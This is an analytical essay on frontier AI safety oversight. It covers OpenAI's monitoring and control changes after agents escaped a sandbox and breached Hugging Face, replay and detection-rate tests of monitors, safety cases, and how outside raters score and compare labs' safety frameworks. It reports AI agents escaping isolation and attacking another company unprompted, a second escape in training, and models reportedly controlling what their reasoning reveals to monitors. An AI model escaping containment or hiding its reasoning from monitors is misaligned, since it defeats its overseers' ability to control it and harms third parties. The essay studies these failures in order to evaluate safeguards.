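By 18 August, OpenAI had begun redesigning its research systems so that one compromised component could not by itself give a model unauthorized internet access. It had also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and for all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. It also said it would revise its framework.

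OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access, and describes teams of the company's strongest models constantly trying to break out of its systems. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, that OpenAI can now stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to build its own off switch.

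These changes match the sub-claims in the table fairly well. The new rules address coverage and response, the control system addresses shutdown, and the internal attacks produce evidence about isolation. How much confidence the changes justify depends on results, and OpenAI has published only a few.

### The replay test

The best-known result comes from OpenAI, which replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. OpenAI reported in October that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Business Today notes that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident. The actual alert in that incident came about a week after the breach.

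The replay was a worthwhile check on the new monitors. If they had missed the July attack, running them on more tests would not have helped. Their success suggests that OpenAI's main problem in July was a lack of monitoring on these tests, which is relatively easy to fix.

But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, knowing what had happened. A monitor that detected only the July agents' exact actions would pass the replay but miss every other kind of attack. A monitor that raised an alert on every run would also pass. Statisticians avoid the first problem by testing a model on data they didn't use to build it. The equivalent here is to test the monitors on an attack their designers had never seen.

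One success is also very little data. Even if the replay were a fair trial, catching one attack out of one would be compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true detection rate as low as 5 percent. OpenAI would have to catch 29 unseen attacks in a row to show a rate of at least 90 percent. The recorded agents couldn't respond to being watched, either. Diario TI reports that OpenAI believes its advanced models have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals, so monitors might find less in a future model's reasoning.

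The replay shows when an alert would have gone out, but not whether anyone would have acted on it. In June, an alert had failed to stop the evaluation. Diario TI says that false alarms still prevented OpenAI from running all alerts around the clock, and that in October only alerts about frontier training could reach someone at any hour, while the rest were limited to working hours. The July tests were evaluations, and 11 July was a Saturday. If the working-hours limit applies to evaluations, an alert could have gone unread for much of the 30 hours.

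An incident on 20 September is better evidence, because the monitors had to deal with something new. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The isolation had failed again, a month after OpenAI announced stronger controls, but the incident counts in favour of the monitoring, which caught the failure as a backup safeguard should.

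Successes like this can still make monitoring look more effective than it is. OpenAI knows about the September escape because its monitors caught it, and an escape they missed might not appear in its records. To estimate how many attacks the monitors miss, someone has to plant attacks and count how many are caught. OpenAI uses simulated attacks, but Diario TI found no detection rates in OpenAI's October post and no published independent validation of the replay.

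OpenAI could estimate part of the missing number from traffic it already samples. The system's first layer looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of the traffic that this layer doesn't flag to the next layer. The problems found in that sample would allow OpenAI to estimate how much the first layer misses, but not how much gets past both layers.

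### Safety cases during training

On 28 September, eight days after the second escape, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would meet the standard of a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". Safety cases usually support a decision to put a system into use, but by July the danger was arising before release, so it makes sense to ask for the argument earlier.

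OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the recommendations include tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, setting levels at which developers stop the run, and storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release.

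Several senior managers would review each run's safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. A veto is useful because one reviewer with a good objection can't be outvoted. But all the reviewers IT之家 mentions work for the company that wants to finish the run.

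The November post says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Both posts describe a process. To judge the reasoning, an outsider would need a completed case for a particular model, with its evidence and open doubts, even if OpenAI had to remove sensitive details.

OpenAI showed that it is willing to hold a model back when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and of staying within its permissions. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. If so, the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would act when safety and sales conflict. thezvi doubts that the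 training guidelines would be enough, but thinks they would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed requiring every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this requirement and what role governments might have.

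### Borrowed words

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute object that AI developers use terms from safety engineering without its rigor. Their paper is mainly about military uses of AI, where they worry that officials may approve a system because a term like "safety case" suggests it meets established standards.

In safety engineering, someone first decides how much risk is tolerable, and a safety case then shows that a system stays within that limit for a specific use in a defined environment. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind's framework for reversing this order by using the safety case to set the limit. They also say that the framework treats the safety case as a safeguard, although a safety case is meant to examine hazards and show that the safeguards work.

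Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the claims in "affirmative cases" are too vague to verify. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic's policy, which called for a case explaining how the company has reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". They want a number for acceptable risk and evidence about the whole system. They also object to replacing older techniques, such as fault trees, with red-teaming.

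Judging whether safeguards are enough raises the question of who should decide if a risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis, thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that society decides whether to accept it.

Events since then have supported much of this criticism. A conventional hazard analysis of the July tests would have considered a sandbox failure and found that much of the other protection was switched off. But the paper also treats the idea that models might act autonomously and cause harm as speculative, and the incident counts against that view because OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to.

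The main reply is that the old methods need to change because nobody can fully specify what a frontier model will do. A language model has no list of parts with known failure rates, and further training can change its behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that it can be constructive to adapt systematic safety thinking to capability tests.

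This reply justifies using different evidence, such as planted attacks in place of component failure rates, but not leaving out the risk limit, because a developer can say how much harm it would tolerate without being able to predict the model's behaviour. The reply is also less convincing for sandboxes, alert systems and off switches, which are ordinary engineering. A developer can specify and test these much as other industries do, provided that it allows for a model that may actively look for a way out. A safety case for training can rely mostly on these controls. After release, when the model has internet access and millions of users, OpenAI has to depend more on the model's own behaviour, and the methods used in other industries are much less useful.

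## How outside raters score frameworks, and how far the scores can be trusted

Few outsiders can see a developer's test data or safety cases, but anyone can read its framework, so several groups grade frameworks or the companies behind them. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) that grades can expose weaknesses, inform the public and push companies that want to look responsible to compete on safety. Grades help only if higher-graded frameworks are in fact better.

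### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In the March 2026 version of its study, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies on METR's list. They used 65 criteria drawn from Campos and colleagues, in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them against a limit, treating them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks).

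Each company gets a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, which makes 780 scores. A criterion scores 0 if the framework never mentions it, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, 25 for a partial treatment, 50 for a moderate one, 75 for a substantial one, and 90 or 100 for an excellent one. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension by how important they thought each one was.

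One researcher gave initial scores for three of the dimensions, and another for governance. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
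| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Anthropic has the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere has the lowest. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate what a company would score if it matched the best framework on every criterion. They report 51 percent in their results table but 54 percent in their abstract, which is the figure that follows from their definition. The lower figure uses OpenAI's score of 28 percent for risk analysis, while combining the best scores on the individual criteria gives 39 percent. Either way, a framework that combined the best commitments companies have already published would score about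 three times the median.

One company might not be able to keep all those commitments. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

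Three areas are especially weak:

- **Unknown risks.** No company scores above 10 percent for looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet. Most frameworks cover two to four familiar risks and describe no process for finding others.
- **Risk tolerance.** No company reaches 25 percent. Meta comes closest, with 22 percent, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, but it doesn't say what probability of each it would accept.
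- **Loss of control.** The median score is 6 percent for measures against models that escape human control. OpenAI leads with 30 percent for describing what such measures should achieve, though it sets no measurable targets.

The low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational because they come from industries like aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Companies could improve most easily on governance, where the median score is 20 percent but combining the best existing commitments would score 75 percent. Risk committees and internal audits are routine in banking, so a developer can copy them. Scores for risk analysis, by contrast, may be low because nobody yet knows how to do it well for frontier AI.

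### Other ways to grade

Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It has seven criteria, 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete, and six grades from A to F. Credibility and robustness cover whether following the framework would keep risks acceptable. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment cover whether the company will follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny cover whether outsiders can check these things.

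The credibility criterion comes closest to measuring scientific grounding, because it covers the evidence for a company's choice of thresholds, tests and safeguards. It doesn't take current best practice as the standard. Alaga and colleagues mention that an ideal framework might forbid training frontier models until someone could formally verify their safety. A company could therefore follow every current recommendation and still deserve a poor grade. The paper grades only unnamed sample frameworks, as an illustration, so it doesn't show how real ones would score.

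The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies as a whole. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

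Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

A few of the indicators are weak evidence of how safely a company works. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A careful company might decline to sign that call because it disagrees with the policy. In the safety frameworks domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− without having published a framework, one step below xAI, which has one. Panellists gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

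AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers much more than frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated it in September 2025, so it is of limited use for judging companies today.

These ratings aren't fully independent of each other. The institute's four indicators for safety frameworks are SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI supplied the evidence, though the panel decided the grades. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of technical safety research. The index and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second on frameworks, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two teams had worked separately.

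### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI's study gives Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch also gives Google DeepMind 20 percent, but gives Meta only 5 percent.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater counts. They read only the framework, while other raters also count safety research and companies' published reports about their models. Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm could occur and how the company would monitor a model after release. Google DeepMind's has more discretionary wording, such as the statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

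The Future of Life Institute's grades support this explanation. Its panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C− for safety frameworks, a gap of one step. The gap was also one step on governance, but two to four steps in the other four domains. Most of Google DeepMind's overall lead therefore comes from evidence that SaferAI deliberately leaves out.

SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, also counted other public documents. Stelling and colleagues dropped them because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a report on one model describes what a company did once. They also thought that counting everything would favour large companies that publish more. These are good reasons, but the narrower scope leaves out relevant work. Anthropic scores zero for seeking out unknown risks, although it published research in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, a method that can find them. The score is correct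 because the framework contains no such commitment, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic has never done the work.

SaferAI's figures are therefore the better guide to choosing between the two companies' frameworks, but a choice between the companies requires the wider evidence. Percentages can't be compared across raters, so Google DeepMind's 20 percent from both doesn't show that the raters agree.

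### How much the ranking depends on the weights

SaferAI gives its four dimensions equal weight, so Anthropic's overall score is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or 34.25, and OpenAI's is (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 4, or 33.25. There is no scientific reason why the dimensions should count equally. A reader who cares most about evidence might double the weight of risk analysis, which covers risk tolerance and how thresholds follow from it:

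*Anthropic: (26 + 2 × 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 5 = 31.6*

*OpenAI: (32 + 2 × 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 5 = 32.2*

OpenAI is now ahead, and it takes the lead once risk analysis counts for more than about 1.6 times as much as each other dimension. The order of Meta and Google DeepMind is just as sensitive to the weights, because doubling the weight of risk treatment puts Google DeepMind ahead by 21.6 to 21.0.

Even this test's result depends on which of SaferAI's numbers one uses. An appendix to the study gives OpenAI 25 percent for risk analysis, while the main text gives 28. The difference comes from one criterion, a commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short, on which OpenAI gets 25 percent in the appendix and 50 in the main text. With the appendix figure, doubling the weight of risk analysis leaves Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 31.6 to 31.0. The discussion section also gives OpenAI 39 percent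 for governance, while the results table has 35. Using 39 in the table would tie the two companies at 34.25.

These look like leftovers from earlier rounds of scoring, and none of them changes the overall pattern. But they show that a one-step difference on one criterion, or one outdated figure, can determine which company ranks first, so journalists and companies should not give much weight to Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

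Larger differences are more reliable. Anthropic scores at least as high in all four dimensions as nine of the other eleven companies, all but OpenAI and Meta, so no choice of weights could put any of those nine above it. Cohere scores below the median in every dimension, so its low position doesn't depend on the weights either.

### Would other raters give the same scores?

No one appears to have published a measure of how closely independent raters of safety frameworks agree. SaferAI's scores can't provide one, because its reviewers saw the first researcher's scores before giving their opinions. The appliedAI Institute's study of startups had the same problem because its reviewers checked labels that language models had already assigned.

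As a rough estimate, disagreement might put each score off at random by about 12 points, half the distance between a "partial" 25 and a "moderate" 50. If the 65 criteria had equal weights, most of these errors would cancel, leaving each company's total off by about 1.5 points (12 divided by the square root of 65). Two companies would then have to be about 4 points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Meta's over Google DeepMind are only 1 point each, so they could be due to chance, but OpenAI's 9-point lead over third-placed G42 probably isn't.

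Real errors would probably cancel out less, because some criteria have much more weight than others, and a rater who misunderstands how one company writes may misjudge its framework on many criteria.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring requires judgement and that the boundary between "partial" and "moderate" isn't always sharp. Their main reply is that readers can check the scores, because they published the quotations and reasoning behind every one, more than 100,000 words in all, along with suggestions for improvement. This is a strong reply, since a company that thinks it deserved 50 percent instead of 25 can point to the passage it thinks the raters misread. But the published reasoning can't show how often a second team scoring the same frameworks would reach different results.

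The Future of Life Institute's panel has more people and a wider range of expertise, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could therefore mean that all the panellists chose C or that half chose A and half chose F. Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C with a score of 2.28, which is 0.02 below the C+ boundary, and the institute still calls it a C+ in one place in its text.

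Alaga and colleagues suggest a Delphi study, in which experts first grade alone, then discuss their reasons in a workshop and may change their grades. Publishing the grades from both rounds would show how much the experts agreed before they influenced each other. SaferAI could also ask a second team to score a random sample of its 780 pairs without seeing the original scores. A hundred pairs would be enough for a first estimate of how closely the two teams agree, and would take far less work than repeating the study.

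### Does a higher score mean a better framework?

Stelling and colleagues say that they assess whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising an outside audit even if it then hires an auditor without the necessary expertise. This is again a problem of construct validity, because the score measures how completely a document covers certain topics, but readers may take it as a measure of safety.

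SaferAI's scale makes that mistake easier because it describes a company's implementation at 100 percent as "exemplary", although the raters saw only the company's framework. Semafor's article *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier edition of the ratings, accordingly said that 100 percent meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

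Companies don't always do what their frameworks promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on the model's capabilities and tests), even though it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, describes implementation of the twelve frameworks as mixed. OpenAI had SaferAI's second-highest score for risk treatment, but its monitors weren't running on the tests from which its agents escaped in July 2026. One incident can't show that the scores are useless, especially since companies with weaker models have fewer chances to fail this way. Someone could test the scores properly by listing the commitments that came due at each company and checking whether companies with higher scores kept more of them.

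Scoring firm language above cautious language may also encourage empty promises. A developer that writes "may" because it doesn't yet know what will work scores lower than one that writes "will" without a plan. Stelling and colleagues recognise that companies might make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They still have good reason to prefer firm language, because outsiders can at least tell when a company breaks a definite promise.

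SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses, because it contributed to G42's framework and then ranked it third. G42 gets 90 percent for both its management risk committee and its external audits, the highest score on each criterion. Its framework may be better on these points, perhaps because SaferAI gave good advice, but G42 also had help from people who knew what SaferAI considers good practice, and the scores don't show how much that helped. Removing G42 leaves the median at 18 percent, so the conflict hardly affects the findings about the industry. It matters much more for G42's own rank, so an outside team should have scored that framework.

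The criteria raise a similar concern, because Campos, Papadatos and Murray helped write both the proposal that set them out and the study that applies them. Another group might choose different criteria or doubt that practices from nuclear power suit AI. In defence of the criteria, Stelling and colleagues note that many of them match practices that had broad support in an earlier survey of experts, and that they resemble parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

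### What a score can show about scientific grounding

A company's overall score covers much besides scientific grounding, such as whether the company has a risk officer or protects whistleblowers. These arrangements may make a company more likely to act on its evidence, but they don't make its thresholds or tests more accurate. The scores on the few criteria that deal directly with grounding are a better guide to it than the overall score.

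| What the framework should contain | Best score | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk models for the dangers it covers | 50% | Meta, xAI |
| A risk tolerance stated as probability times severity | 0% | None |
| Reasons to think its thresholds and safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | 50% | Google DeepMind |
| Test methods that match what a realistic attacker could get from the model | 90% | OpenAI |
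| Proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 25% | Six companies |
| Replication of capability tests by outsiders | 50% | Anthropic |
| A promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% | None |

The pattern across individual criteria is more informative than any of the totals. Companies can describe good testing, but they offer much less to connect the test results to an acceptable level of risk or to show that their safeguards are strong enough. This pattern doesn't depend on how the criteria are weighted, although another rater might score some of them a step higher or lower.

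Low scores here are better evidence than high ones. If no framework states a tolerance as probability times severity, readers can't use the frameworks to check whether a company has exceeded its limit, even if the company has an internal figure. A high score shows only that the company has written down something to test. For example, OpenAI's 90 percent for test methods means that its framework describes several sensible ways to bring out a model's abilities. Checking whether its staff used them well on a particular model would require the test records.

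## How two versions of a framework are compared

A score applies to one version of a framework, and developers revise their frameworks often. Google DeepMind published four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, and xAI published at least five between February 2025 and June 2026, including drafts. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened across revisions without clear justification. They add that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening when the developer doesn't provide a log of its changes. Readers can still learn a lot by comparing the versions carefully.

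### A procedure

A reviewer starts by matching clauses between the two versions. The reviewer notes the exact date of each version, because even a draft can exist in two forms (xAI dated one draft 10 February 2025 and another 20 February), and then makes a redline, a copy of the revised document that marks every deletion and addition. Software does this in seconds, but if the developer has reorganised the document, the redline marks nearly everything as new. The reviewer therefore takes each sentence in the old version that makes a promise or sets a limit and looks for the sentence in the new version that serves the same purpose, wherever it appears. Old promises with no match are the easiest changes to miss, because nothing in the new version shows that they are gone.

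Reviewers next mark whether each change affects the framework's scope (the models, dangers and uses it covers), thresholds, evidence or safeguards. They also mark changes in discretion (whether the developer is required or only allowed to act) and oversight (who checks, and whether they work for the developer).

Raters then score both versions on the same rubric, such as SaferAI's 65 criteria, ideally without knowing which version is newer. They compare the scores criterion by criterion because the total can miss changes. If making a promise optional lowers the score on one criterion by 25 points and adding a new limit raises the score on another of equal weight by 25, the total stays the same even though the framework has changed.

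The fourth step is a back-test, in which the reader applies both versions to past models or events and checks whether the verdicts differ. For each case, a version can require action, not require it, or leave the question open. If there are too few past cases, the reader can invent some, but should do so before studying the new wording. Otherwise it is too easy to pick cases that embarrass the developer.

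Finally, the reviewer asks the developer for the reason for the change and the supporting evidence, which California law now requires developers to publish in some cases. A good answer identifies what went wrong with the old clause and includes the data.

| Result for a clause | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The new text covers every case the old one did and adds cases or duties | Improvement |
| A duty disappears or becomes optional, or a case that required action no longer does, and the developer shows no evidence that the old rule was wrong | Weakening |
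| Duties, scores and back-test results all stay the same | Rewording |
| The old text settled a case and the new one leaves it open, or the two versions limit different things | No verdict on strictness, though an open case also makes the clause harder to check |

A looser rule can be an improvement if good evidence supports it, for example if a developer shows that its old threshold kept flagging harmless models. One revision can also contain all four results, and combining them into a single verdict requires judging which dangers matter most. Stelling and colleagues point out that a stated risk tolerance would help, because readers could compare every revised threshold with it.

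### Lakatos's test for revisions

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos worked on a similar problem. Scientists rarely abandon a theory when an observation contradicts it. They usually adjust it instead, and Lakatos wanted to separate good adjustments from bad ones. In a 1970 essay, he called a change progressive if the new theory predicts something the old one didn't and some of those predictions turn out to be right. He called a change degenerating if it only protects the theory from refutation.

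The discovery of Neptune illustrates this. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted it would be. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. This saved the theory and also gave observers a place to point their telescopes, and they found the planet in 1846. Supposing an undetectable force would have saved the theory just as well, but nobody would have learned anything from it.

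Suppose a developer claims that its filters keep weapons advice from novices, and a red team gets the advice through very long conversations. The developer could improve the filters and predict that an outside team will fail in at least 95 of 100 long conversations. Or it could claim instead that the filters are only meant to stop "casual" misuse. Both revisions are consistent with the red team's result, but only the first makes a new prediction that outsiders can test.

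This test suits a framework's claims about causes, measurements and safeguards, but not choices such as where to set a threshold for harm. xAI's August 2025 version focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December, xAI (2025) adopted California law's definition, which has a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither threshold is a prediction, so the change can't be progressive or degenerating. It is more useful to ask who made the choice and why.

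Promises about conduct fall somewhere in between. "We will shut the system down" predicts what the company will do, and events can prove it wrong, but it predicts nothing about AI.

Lakatos judged a series of changes over time, and he thought a degenerating line of research could recover. One bad revision is therefore weak evidence about a developer, though several in a row are stronger.

### xAI, February to August 2025

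xAI (2025) published the draft used here on 20 February and promised an update within three months. The update came after six, when xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August.

| Clause | February draft | August version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | xAI's models, including current ones | Improvement |
| Imminent threat: telling law enforcement | "Would immediately notify" | "May notify", if xAI decides it is warranted | Weakening |
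| Imminent threat: blocking accounts, shutting down, reviewing the event afterwards | "Would" | "May" | Weakening |
| Testing of safeguards by outside red teams | "Will" | No commitment | Weakening |
| When safeguards are adequate | Only if benchmark scores are within the stated thresholds | Some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark scores | Weakening |
| Biology and chemistry | Example limits on test scores | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | No verdict, since the limits are on different things |
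| Lying under pressure | Example limit of under 50% | Firm limit of under 1 in 2 | Improvement |

The February draft said "would", which is natural in a draft about future models, and one would expect the final policy to change it to "will". The August version says "may" instead, which is a weaker commitment. The February draft also left xAI some discretion, because it introduced the list as steps xAI would "potentially" take, but it did say that xAI "would take steps" of some kind. Suppose xAI learned that a group was using Grok, its AI model, to prepare an attack, and did nothing. That would have broken the February promise, had the model been covered, but it wouldn't break the August one.

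The August text still includes outside testing. xAI reports that independent assessors found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. These assessors measured the models' abilities, but the February promise was about whether outsiders could break the safeguards. A test of hacking ability gives little evidence of how easily someone could get a model to help with a pathogen.

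The change in scope counts in xAI's favour more than it might seem to, because the February draft covered no model that existed or was in development. The draft's firmer promises therefore did not bind xAI on the models it was offering.

Readers can also back-test the draft's numbers against the scores xAI printed beside them. xAI had not yet set actual thresholds, so the draft used placeholders with example values. On all four tests where xAI gave an existing model's score, the score was over the example limit.

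| Test | Example limit | Score of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| Hazardous cybersecurity, multiple choice | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) |
| Practical virology | 15% | 35.4% (best models, January 2025) |
| Professional hacking challenges | 30% | 35% (leading model, 2024) |

If the limits applied to a model's ability without safeguards, they would have ruled out models that already existed. They make more sense as limits on what a model does with its safeguards on, but xAI didn't specify this.

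The August version sets two numerical limits, so a measurement could show that xAI had exceeded them, but they may not limit anything important. One limit is on lying, as measured by MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers when someone pressures it to lie. A model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The Future of Life Institute found that neither number was tied to a specific threat scenario or to particular safeguards. The other limit, on biology and chemistry queries, at least addresses a recognised danger, and xAI backed it with filters for five steps that it and outside experts had identified as critical to making a weapon.

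The August version was therefore meaningfully broader in scope and slightly more precise, but weaker on emergencies and outside checks. The weakening is more worrying because xAI gave no reason for it in the new text.

xAI has revised the framework at least twice since. The December version kept both limits and the four uses of "may". It also added periodic audits, but gave the job to "risk owners", the staff already responsible for reducing the risks, who would be auditing their own work.

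The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has neither limit. It adds harmful manipulation to the dangers covered and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI also promises that it "will only proceed" with a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable, which is firmer than anything in the August text. A model that answers 1 in 10 restricted queries would fail the August limit, but nobody outside xAI can tell whether it would fail now, because the company refers to "risk tiers" without stating them. The new version still says that xAI "may" block accounts, shut down a system and review an incident. It replaces notifying law enforcement with a promise to send incident reports to the authorities when the law requires it.

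### Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) appeared on 4 February 2025, and Google DeepMind published version 3.0 on 22 September.

| Clause | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that speeds up AI research | "Can or has been used" to speed progress up substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Has been used", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Weakening on "can"; harder to check on speed |
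| Help with major cyberattacks | Cuts their cost at least tenfold, compared with using 2024 AI tools | Adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI | No verdict |
| Automated attacks on poorly defended organisations | Separate threshold | No separate threshold | Weakening |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Exploratory threshold | Improvement |
| When a safety case must come first | Before general public release | Before any external release, and before large-scale internal use of models that pass an AI research threshold | Improvement |
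| If safeguards fall short | Plan "may involve" putting development or release on hold | No such sentence | Slight weakening |
| Who reviews the plans | Names three internal councils as examples | "Appropriate" governance bodies | Weakening |
| Updates | Periodic review | An update at least once a year | Improvement |

Suppose Google adopts a new model and then measures AI progress at 1.8 times the 2020–2024 rate. Progress that used to take a year now takes a little under seven months, compared with six months if the rate had doubled. Version 2.0 gives doubling as its example, so the model would most naturally be read as close to the threshold but not past it. The "e.g." before the example leaves some room to dispute that reading, but both sides would be arguing about the same number.

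Version 3.0 does not specify whether 1.8 times is "substantial" or which years count as "historical", and the choice of years can change the 1.8 figure. The rates below are illustrative.

| Meaning of "historical" | Average rate, with 2020–2024 as 1 | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | 1.0 | 1.8 times |
| A longer period that includes slower years | 0.8 | 2.25 times |
| Recent years, when AI had already sped up the work | 1.5 | 1.2 times |

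The same measurement can therefore be well above or well below the old example of 2. If Google compared each year with the one before, a steady rise of 20 percent a year would double the pace in four years, though no single year would look dramatic. The new wording could also be stricter than the old, since someone might well call 1.8 times substantial, but nobody can tell from the text whether it is stricter or looser.

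Whether a model crosses this threshold also matters more in version 3.0. Both versions recommend the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, for a model that crosses it. Under version 3.0, Google also needs an approved safety case before using such a model internally on a large scale.

Dropping "can" probably matters more than dropping the number. If a model could double the pace of research but Google hadn't yet used it that way, it would cross the threshold in version 2.0 but not in version 3.0. Yet someone who stole that model could use its full ability immediately. Google DeepMind partly addresses this by still setting earlier alert thresholds, meant to warn it before a model reaches the main one. It also says it can judge this danger partly from its own research progress, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than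 it does. This is a reasonable argument for watching actual use, but not for ignoring what a model could do.

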